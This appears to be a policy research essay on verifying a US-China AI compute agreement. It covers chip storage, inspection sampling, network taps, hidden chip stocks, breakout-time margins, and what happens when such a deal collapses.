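The owner would give inspectors a list with the serial number and location of every chip. Opening every crate would take too long, but inspectors can open a random sample instead. Suppose the owner has filled 5% of the crates with dummy chips. If inspectors open 60 crates, the chance that all of them are genuine is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of catching the fraud. If only 1% of the crates hold dummies, they need to open about 300 for the same chance. These sample sizes barely change with the size of the warehouse, so checking a warehouse of 100,000 crates takes little more work than checking one of 10,000.

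A printed serial number is easy to forge, so inspectors could instead connect each sampled chip to a test machine and have the chip sign a random number with the key its manufacturer built in. They should also time the chip on a known calculation, because otherwise an owner could send its broken chips to the warehouse and keep the good ones running.

### Checking that the chips stay apart

Stored chips are fairly easy to monitor. A warehouse with a 50-kilowatt power supply could run fewer than 40 H100s, at 1.3 kilowatts each. To use the rest, the owner would have to truck them out or bring in new power lines, and either should be visible on camera.

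A tamper-evident seal shows that somebody has opened a container, but only when an inspector next looks at it. Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days and the owner needs 40 days to get the chips ready. If the owner breaks the seals just after a visit, other governments get only ten days' warning. Cameras that send pictures continuously would give them nearly 40 days' warning.

Seals and cameras probably can't verify separation and custody without people present. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how rivals could monitor existing hardware, expresses doubt that anyone will soon make equipment that a highly capable state can't tamper with undetected. It therefore calls for constant physical monitoring, possibly by vetted guards from different backgrounds. The guards would record who enters the building and which devices each visitor touches,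 while sensors would detect radio or sound signals that might carry data out.

If the chips stay in their racks without fast cables, inspectors have to check the links between them instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that the hardware itself could help confirm how a cluster is connected. Until such hardware exists, inspectors would have to check the cabling behind the racks.

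Joint keys are harder to check than missing cables. An inspector can see that a socket is empty, but not whether a manufacturer has hidden a way around the lock among a chip's billions of transistors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists detecting such a bypass among the unsolved problems. It would require scanning the chip's layout and confirming that it matches the published design.

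*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is stricter still. It tells each government to distrust any processor it didn't make and assemble at home, even after an inspection. By that standard, China couldn't rely on locks in American chips, and the United States couldn't fully rely on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

### Watching the chips that keep running

An agreement that leaves some chips running also has to show that they aren't taking part in a prohibited training run. The interconnect prototype described earlier relied on software that the developer could falsify. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* tries to avoid this with network taps, which would work as follows:

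1. Each tap converts the traffic between servers into digital fingerprints, known as hashes.
2. The inspecting government receives only the signed hashes. The owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspecting government picks some hashes at random and asks the owner for the matching data.
4. The owner loads that data into a computer with no outside connection, which checks it against the hashes and repeats some of the work.
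5. The computer releases an answer in a format agreed in advance, such as whether the job ran an approved model.

The owner can't alter a record afterwards, and doesn't know which records it will have to produce. If one job in 10,000 breaks the rules, an audit of 30,000 random jobs has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

Neither government has to trust the other's processors. Several devices from different suppliers would compute each hash, and a mismatch between their results would reveal a fault or fraud. The taps would do one fixed job and run no software that an attacker could change. The goal is a design that uses components already on the market, takes weeks or months to install, and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

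These are targets for a design that its author doesn't yet consider ready for laboratory attack tests. The design is also meant to detect a government cheating in secret. A government that no longer minded being caught could rip out the taps, which would warn others but not stop it.

False alarms are a further difficulty. A hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The author expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even one error in a million would produce a false alarm every day or so. The draft proposes that both governments agree beforehand on a series of deeper checks that ends in a clear finding of error or fraud. It cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as an example of what happens without such checks.

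### The chips nobody counted

When a party must store most of its chips, a small undercount can leave it with substantially more usable chips than the agreement allows. Suppose a country has 100 chips and agrees to store 90% of them, but inspectors never learn about five. The country declares 95, stores 85.5 and keeps 9.5. With the hidden five, it has 14.5 chips available instead of ten, which is 45% more than the agreement allows.

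If *u* is the uncounted share of the stock and *s* is the share that the party must store, the excess is *u* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*):

| Share to be stored | Excess if 1.5% is uncounted | Excess if 5% is uncounted | Excess if 10% is uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 13.5% | 45% | 90% |
| 99% | 149% | 495% | 990% |

A stricter agreement therefore needs a more accurate count of chips. The advantage from hiding chips is also larger than the excess alone suggests, because the hidden chips can be assembled and running while the rival's are in crates.

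The 1.5% column corresponds to Plan A. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the plan, says that the two governments would track 98.5% of chips. It doesn't explain the calculation. The plan's two methods for finding existing chips could produce the figure if, for example, large data centres held 90% of the chips and sales records led to 85% of the remainder:

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.985.

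If the records led to only half of the remainder, the total would be 95%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well investigators can trace chips outside the large sites, which is the part they know least about. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose which chips to lose, whereas a government planning to cheat would hide the ones with the worst paperwork.

A worldwide average could also conceal a serious problem in one country. In Forethought's account of Plan A, China has 8% of the world's compute before the deal. If all the untracked 1.5% were Chinese, China would be hiding almost a fifth of its stock. If the agreement required countries to store 90% of their compute, China would keep about 2.7 times its permitted amount.

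In absolute terms, 1.5% might be a lot. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% of them would be 300,000. Running together at half their top speed, they could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in about 39 days.

The 98.5% estimate may still be right, and it may be high enough for Plan A, which lets the declared stock grow until the missing chips hardly matter. They would matter more under an agreement to store chips. But Plan A would also make it easier for a covert project to use the best methods without stealing them, because the AI Futures Project wants all AI research to be public. According to the summary, the plan also assumes that untrackable compute will become feasible in about ten years, so the estimate applies only until then.

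### What the records can show

Inspectors can notice missing chips only if they know how many there should be. Production records are the best place to start, because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips (United Nations, *Verification of Frontier AI*, 2025). Auditors could take the number of chips TSMC shipped, subtract those that owners had declared or certifiably destroyed, and look for the rest.

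Outsiders already make rough estimates of how much AI computing power exists. Epoch AI's public database of chip sales, updated on 24 November 2026, uses financial reports and company disclosures to estimate how much computing power each type of chip has added (*AI chips*). Such data can help estimate the total, but locating the chips is harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public information on more than 500 systems worldwide and estimated that they represented only 10 to 20% of what existed. Inspectors with access to company books should do much better.

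Chinese production is the largest gap. SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 differ by 50%. The gap may widen if China relies more on its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s while it tried to build up its own chip industry, The Straits Times reported. Each H200 sold under licence leaves a record in the United States, while a Huawei chip made in China may leave records only there. China has as little reason to trust Nvidia's figures as the United States has to trust Chinese records.

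An overestimate would cause trouble too. If American analysts believed that China had 2.1 million chips and it really had 2 million, China would seem to be hiding 100,000. It couldn't resolve the discrepancy by handing over the missing chips, because they never existed. Both governments would have to share their factories' records, including those of faulty chips, well before they agreed on how much to store.

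### Hiding chips in small clusters

A covert stock of 300,000 H100s in one place would draw about 390 megawatts, roughly half as much as San Diego. A government worried about satellite detection might instead spread the chips across thousands of sites, each just below the 16-H100 limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and train over the internet.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines whether small clusters could be secretly linked to train a model. The agreement already prohibited this, but inspectors who found one cluster would see only a legal number of chips, and its owner could deny any connection to the others. The paper estimates how well such a network could train a model, using a simulator built for the study that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks than anyone has tried.

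The study led MIRI to change the definition of a covered cluster. It now includes any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This also deals with the loophole described earlier, in which 16 H200s could hold a copy of Kimi K3, because only nine H200s fit under the new limit.

MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model in this way and requires five times as many sites. A cheater would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. The United States and China could inspect sites at random or when they suspected cheating. The cheater might disguise its network traffic, but evidence at one site could lead inspectors to the others.

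MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, partly because the agreement would protect and reward whistleblowers. But the chance that someone reports it depends on who the technicians are. If 500 people know about the operation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. If a security service picks people who each have only a 0.1% chance of reporting it, the chance that all stay silent rises to about 61%. Baker and colleagues also say the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear, because it depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. MIRI's conclusion is therefore more convincing for a company, or for a government with a free press, than for a state that can threaten its technicians' families.

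It also applies only to training. A cheating party that only ran existing models would create no traffic between sites for inspectors to follow, and might need dozens of sites instead of tens of thousands.

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and reviewed the existing proposals. They divide verification into two tasks, confirming that declared uses of compute follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. The second includes both secret work at known data centres and hidden data centres. They find six largely independent "layers" of evidence that could support both tasks:

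| Layer | How it would work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their own work | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices record the data between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare declared work with a site's total activity | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
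| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others. The three that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. The three that rely on equipment will probably remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress.

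Several layers are much safer than one if they fail independently. If each layer misses half of all violations, six together miss fewer than 2%. But existing chips at a hidden site would have no taps, sensors or working lock, so the three layers that rely on devices would all fail together. The three that rely on people would remain, and those would miss about 12%. Baker and colleagues limit their study to uses of thousands of chips over several months, which leaves out a cluster of 16 chips.

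The other large study, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, came out of the University of Oxford. Its authors deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to train a large model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. They then rated several kinds of agreement:

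| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer AI chips to another state | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

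One scheme for regulating data centres would put simple monitoring devices at each site. Computers in a separate data centre that both sides had verified could then analyse the evidence without revealing it. This is similar to the network-tap design above.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about pooled resources because the partners routinely see what happens to them. That favours the jointly owned cluster described earlier over locks on chips that each country keeps at home. Their "no" for regulating data centres today is less discouraging for storage, because it concerns rules about what running chips compute, which inspectors don't need to know about chips in a crate. Inspectors could check that seals are intact and cables are missing years before they could check workloads, although the problem of the covert stock would be the same.

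### What inspectors would learn

Governments might refuse even effective inspections because inspectors could learn too much. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections could help distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they were also opportunities to spy. The two sides settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

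*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses this history to argue that better monitoring can make an agreement on AI harder to reach. Its example is a deal under which the United States and China would declare and monitor all training runs above a certain size. To check one run, an inspector might ask about the chips, the links between them, how heavily they were used and what they were running. The answers could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites work for the military. Even summary figures, collected for long enough, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also keep the data and reanalyse it later with better AI.

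Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, and its rival becomes less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home then cite the uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. During the test-ban debate, some opponents stressed that a country might muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was, so each side could choose the assumptions that suited it.

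He proposes "filterability" as a requirement for any monitoring system. Inspectors should receive the answer to the agreed question and as little else as possible, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives an example in which confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form, and the inspected country could insist that inspection teams have members from different backgrounds who watch each other. Baker and colleagues would leave small-scale uses of AI alone, and would require several parties to approve before any monitoring tool could be used for enforcement.

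Daley doubts that any of this has been shown to work against a hostile state. He is right about running clusters, but sealed storage avoids most of the problem, as long as inspectors have confirmed that the chips' memory is empty. Storage does reveal where a country keeps its computing power and how long it would take to reassemble. The agreement depends on the rival knowing this, but the rival could also use the list of warehouses to choose targets.

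Governments have to judge for themselves how much uncertainty to accept, because research can't settle that question. An American president might tolerate a 5% chance of missing 100,000 chips, but the Senate might not. Daley suggests that scientists from both countries test the methods together before negotiators commit to a position. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades. He also wants warnings of a prohibited run to arrive early enough to act on, before the party has trained and copied the model.

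### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the talks as one of the main results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but warns that disputes over access and verification could easily disrupt them.

On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The talks did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, which used the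 Trump administration's name for AI (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The incident channel still wasn't working in mid-November.

Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI systems, VOA reported. That would be the nearest they have come to verification, but each side could share its methods without letting the other test its systems.

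Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human control of military AI at the summit on 19 November, but it doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which military actions the understanding covers (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding also falls in or near the category that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify, even after five years of work.

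Trump has said both that he wants rules for AI and that he doesn't. After his summit with Xi, he told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" and wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). But he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Three days before the summit, his Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

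In the public accounts, none of these steps involves inspection. Neither government has offered to exchange chip inventories, admit the other's inspectors to a data centre or let them install a seal or a network tap.

Researchers have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by the non-profit Safe AI Forum, explores how the two countries might turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that each could check. Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and note that the available methods vary in maturity. They present these as possibilities that need more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies, and they want both countries to be able to trust the research.

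A joint trial could begin without any limit on either country's AI industry. Each country could put a few hundred obsolete chips in a sealed warehouse and let the other try to detect tampering, and neither would reveal much. They would learn how often the seals and cameras raise false alarms, and whether their officials can settle a disagreement about a false alarm.

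## Whether a longer preparation time makes a crisis safer

Preparation time helps only if other governments can use it. When a camera shows trucks leaving a sealed warehouse, somebody has to notice, convince ministers that it isn't a routine repair, and do something that stops the violation. Preparation time therefore has to be longer than the time it takes to detect a violation, decide what to do and respond.

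Consider an invented example. A government that has stored its chips decides to train a forbidden model. It needs 30 days to reassemble its cluster and 60 days to train, so its breakout time is 90 days. Its rival needs 14 days to detect the work, and another 21 to decide on a response and carry it out:

(30 + 60) − (14 + 21) = 55 days.

The rival discovers the violation on day 14 and has to begin its 21-day response by day 69. In the 55 days between, it can ask for an explanation, send inspectors and give the other government a chance to back down.

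If the government only wants to run a model it already has, it might need 2 days of preparation, because a few servers are enough. If the rival takes 35 days to detect the violation and respond, the margin is 2 − 35 = −33 days, so the response comes about a month after the misuse began. Making the whole cluster slower to reassemble wouldn't help. The rival would have to detect the violation and respond within 2 days, which probably requires something automatic, such as a licence that expires every day.

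The margin also depends on chance. Suppose the rival has no cameras and relies on monthly visits, and the violation begins just after one of them. Inspectors return on days 30 and 60, both before the deadline on day 69. If they have a 70% chance of finding the violation on each visit, there is a 9% chance that they miss it both times.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that monthly audits would give a company the chance to misbehave as soon as the auditors left. A small team might also mistake work on a superintelligence for harmless safety research. Plan A would instead publish logs from research data centres as the work happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments could raise the alarm at once. Detection would be much faster, but the decision might take just as long, because experts would still disagree about how to interpret the logs.

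### How better algorithms shrink the margin

Better training methods shorten the run even if no chips move. If efficiency triples each year, the 60-day run takes 20 days after one year and under 7 after two. If reassembly still takes 30 days, the margin falls from 55 days to 15 after one year and to under 2 after two.

The threefold rate is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which Scher and colleagues cite. The paper estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a yearly gain of about 2.8 times, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The data end in 2023 and cover only the first stage of training, so the current rate could lie outside that range.

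| Time since the agreement | Margin at 1.8 times a year | Margin at 3 times a year | Margin at 5.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 55 days | 55 days | 55 days |
| One year | 28 days | 15 days | 6 days |
| Two years | 13 days | Under 2 days | −3 days |

The monthly visits become inadequate even sooner. After one year at the threefold rate, breakout takes 50 days and the rival must begin its response by day 29. If a violation started just after one visit, that deadline would pass before the next.

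Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a violator needs, so the time to reassemble the whole cluster does not set a minimum. Lengthening it from 30 days to 45 would guarantee the rival a margin of 10 days, even if training became instantaneous, only if the violator had to reconnect every chip. In the 30-day example, suppose that reconnection time is proportional to the number of chips and training time is inversely proportional to it. After two years at the threefold rate, the government could reconnect 47% of its chips in 14 days and train for another 14. It would finish on day 28, eight days sooner than if it had waited for the whole cluster, and the rival's margin would be about −7 days.

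A delay that is the same for one chip as for 100,000 would be more reliable than one that grows with the number of chips. Such a delay might come from working out how to defeat a lock or from replacing a transformer that serves the whole building. Extra distance and cabling mostly delay large clusters.

If the agreement allowed the stock of chips to grow, that would shrink the margin too. Suppose efficiency triples in a year while the cluster's computing power doubles every seven months, the rate Epoch AI found for the largest single site. The 60-day run would then take about 6 days. Even if the larger cluster took no longer to reassemble, the margin would be about one day.

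An agreement that caps the size of training runs has a similar problem. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10^24 operations, and they estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that. At the threefold annual rate, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 15 months. The draft's ban on efficiency research and the coalition's power to lower the cap would both help, although inspectors can measure a cluster's power far more easily than they can detect efficiency research.

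### The race to reconnect

The nuclear objection that rivals might race to rearm also applies to chips, but the consequences depend on how long training takes. In another invented case, two countries each have 100,000 chips in storage. The first can reconnect 10,000 a day and finish in 10 days, while the second can reconnect 4,000 a day and finish in 25. If both start reconnecting on the same day and train for 60 days once all their chips are connected, the faster country finishes training on day 70 and the slower one on day 85. By day 70, the slower country has trained for 45 days and is three-quarters done.

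If the training run takes under 7 days, the faster country finishes on about day 17, when the slower one still has eight days of reconnecting to do before it can start training. The 15-day difference in repair speed, which was only a minor disadvantage in the first race, determines the outcome of the second.

As with warheads, the slower country has a reason to start early. If the faster country takes 14 days to notice, the head start cancels all but one day of its advantage. The faster country can safely wait for good evidence only while its advantage is longer than its detection time. With one day to spare, it may act on weak evidence.

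No public comparison exists of how fast countries could reconnect stored chips, but countries differ in how fast they build data centres. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places to build them, largely because major projects move fastest there. Germany has the longest timelines and ranks last. But a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth.

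The same research estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to train crews and streamline construction, and some of those skills would also help them reassemble a stored cluster.

Repair speed matters most between countries with similar stocks of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. A run that took 60 days at the largest site would take more than two years at Horinger, so finishing repairs 15 days sooner would hardly matter. Agreements that make the two sides' stocks more equal, which many people would consider fairer, would also make it more important which side reconnects first.

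The parties could reduce this danger by agreeing on equal reassembly times instead of equal distances or numbers of cables. The faster country would store its chips in a way that took longer to undo, and each could test the other's estimate by watching a small team reconnect a few hundred chips. The drill would give that team some practice, but it would be better than guessing. They could also agree on a daily limit on how many chips either may reconnect, so that a country restarting some for a legitimate reason wouldn't appear to be breaking out.

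### The dry tinder argument

These examples start from the chips the parties have when the agreement fails. If the agreement has let that stock grow, its collapse could leave everyone in more danger than if there had been no agreement. Forethought made this argument against Plan A in July 2026, comparing the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then building huge structures out of dry tinder to study it.

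Plan A pauses software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. By 2033 the world has about 100 times as much compute, and by 2040 about 100 times as much again. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so Forethought multiplies by five for each tenfold increase:

| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
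|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 365 days |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

If other governments needed 35 days to detect the explosion and respond, they would have 330 days to spare in 2030 but would be 20 days too late in 2033.

Both chips and banned algorithms could fuel a rapid explosion. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and governments decide which are too dangerous to use, so a company that broke the deal could adopt all the banned ones almost at once. The number of companies and countries with enough compute for a rapid explosion would also grow during the 2030s. Each would be tempted to go first, for fear that another might start in secret.

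Forethought accepts that the argument's strength depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to cause human extinction anyway, making it 100 times faster could hardly increase the risk. If a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction were only 10%, the extra chips could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

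The speeds in the table are probably too high. A reader commenting on the Forethought post objected that some work takes time regardless of how much compute there is. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, a researcher can't learn from it on the first day. The AI Futures Project's estimate partly allows for such limits, since ten times the compute yields only five times the speed, but nobody has tested whether that ratio holds across a 10,000-fold increase.

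Even a modest amount of unavoidable waiting would make the explosion much longer. If 30 days of the original year are waiting that compute can't shorten, the explosion takes about 43 days in 2033 instead of 15, and about 31 in 2040 instead of less than one. A 35-day response would then finish 8 days before the explosion ends in 2033, but 4 days after it ends in 2040. More compute shortens the explosion in every version of this calculation, which supports Forethought's general argument, but the claim that a year could shrink to a day is much less certain.

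In the discussion under the AI Futures Project launch post, a reader noted that a single breakthrough in algorithms would matter more if companies had been building up compute while suppressing better methods. The breakthrough could then run on far more chips from its first day.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project agrees about the danger. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a project one year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. Plan A would therefore have the new data centres destroyed if the deal broke down. If a rival's troops moved to seize a foreign site, he expects the staff would destroy their own chips first. He says the arrangement should help countries avoid a third world war rather than lead them into one.

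The reply depends on governments being willing to destroy the data centres. When the interviewer asked what would happen if they refused because the economic cost was too high, Kokotajlo described a future with a very pro-AI president and some real progress in safety research. Some American companies say they now see a safe path to superintelligence and start letting their AI systems improve themselves. Other governments have doubts but aren't frightened enough to act, so they hope for the best. He considers this much better than the present course because the world would have had several more years to study the problem, and because the other governments' restraint would show that they thought the risk was fairly low.

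That last inference is weak. In the earlier example, leaders who thought an AI catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as losing their data centres would strike only if doing so lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. They might therefore accept a 4-point increase, which is an enormous risk for everyone else. They might also take too long to decide. Forethought warns that a few days of deliberation could be fatal, since by then the violator might have finished, or copied its model weights and algorithms to safety.

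Forethought's preferred alternative is to ban new data centres and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this very reasonable but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, so any dangerous progress would be permanent. He also explains that a collapse would be slower under this alternative because the parties would have to build extra data centres before using them. The largest sites currently take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI. Other governments would have much more warning of a new site than of an existing cluster being switched to a forbidden use.

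### If only one side's chips can be disabled

Mutual destruction is supposed to return both countries to their old positions, which works only if both lose their new data centres. The table again uses the simplified figures of 80 units of compute for the United States before the deal and 8 for China.

| Data centres disabled | United States | China | Who is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 3,500 | 2,000 | United States, by 1.75 times |
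| Both sides' | 80 | 8 | United States, by 10 times |
| Only America's | 80 | 2,000 | China, by 25 times |
| Only China's | 3,500 | 8 | United States, by about 440 times |

If only America's data centres are disabled, China has 25 times as much compute as the United States had before the deal. By the AI Futures Project's ratio, it could run an intelligence explosion nearly ten times as fast as the United States could have then, so a process that would have taken a year takes about 38 days. The United States can't keep up with its small reserve. If only China's data centres are disabled, the United States is in an even stronger position.

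So the reply fails in the one-sided case, because most of the chips survive and belong to a single government. If that government knows its own chips are safe, it can destroy its rival's without losing anything. A threat meant to discourage cheating would then reward striking first.

Vulnerability could become one-sided without anyone announcing it. One country's engineers might find a way around the remote switches, or the country hosting its data centres might buy better air defences. It would be worse still if a rival captured sites that staff had failed to destroy. If China seized America's data centres intact and could unlock the chips, it would have 5,500 units against 80.

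Regular tests would reduce the uncertainty. Each government could withhold its "continue" messages from a few hundred randomly chosen chips belonging to the other and check that they stopped. But a test shows only that the switch works on that day. Chips with a hidden bypass could stop in every test and still keep running after a real shutdown order. Having both switches and exposed sites gives some protection, since an owner would have to defeat both.

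Even symmetrical destruction wouldn't fully restore the old balance. Forethought notes that China would keep the algorithms that Plan A had made public, and probably the best chip technology. It fears that if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China might win the resulting race and use superintelligence to establish a global dictatorship. It doesn't consider this a decisive objection to Plan A, because it expects the plan to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

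### What happens on the day an agreement fails

An agreement can end when a party formally withdraws, a new government ignores it, or somebody is found to have been cheating. The three measures leave the parties in different positions.

| | Clusters taken apart | Shared keys | Exposed data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody does anything | Chips stay disconnected | Chips stop when their licences expire | Chips keep running |
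| What the owner must do to use them freely | Reconnect them | Break the lock | Prevent the rival from disabling them |
| Likely warning before a large training run | Days or weeks, if cameras still work | Uncertain; the work can happen in secret | Little or none |
| What may start a race | One side repairs faster | One side breaks its locks first | One side can strike safely |
| Protection against running an existing model | Poor, once a few servers are back | Good until somebody unlocks a few chips | Only if the rival acts in time |

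Taking clusters apart depends the least on what politicians do after the agreement collapses. The chips stay in their crates even if a new president doesn't know about the agreement, and anyone who wants them back has to send trucks and technicians. But this delays the owner only once, because the other party has no further control over the chips after the owner has reconnected them.

Shared keys can fail much more suddenly than storage. They are stricter at first, because the chips stop within days unless the agreement allows a baseline for ordinary services. Businesses that had lost access to AI would then put pressure on both governments, and both would have a reason to try to break the locks. They could do this in secret, and whichever succeeded first would have a complete cluster, already cabled and powered, while its rival's chips were still locked.

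For exposed data centres, doing nothing favours the violator. Every chip keeps working until the rival withholds its messages or attacks, so the rival has to make a deliberate and very damaging decision when the two governments trust each other least. Destruction causes a longer delay than the other two measures, because the owner has to make new chips instead of unpacking or unlocking the old ones. But a government that changes its mind the following week can't bring the data centres back, whereas it can leave a crate sealed for one more day and lose almost nothing.
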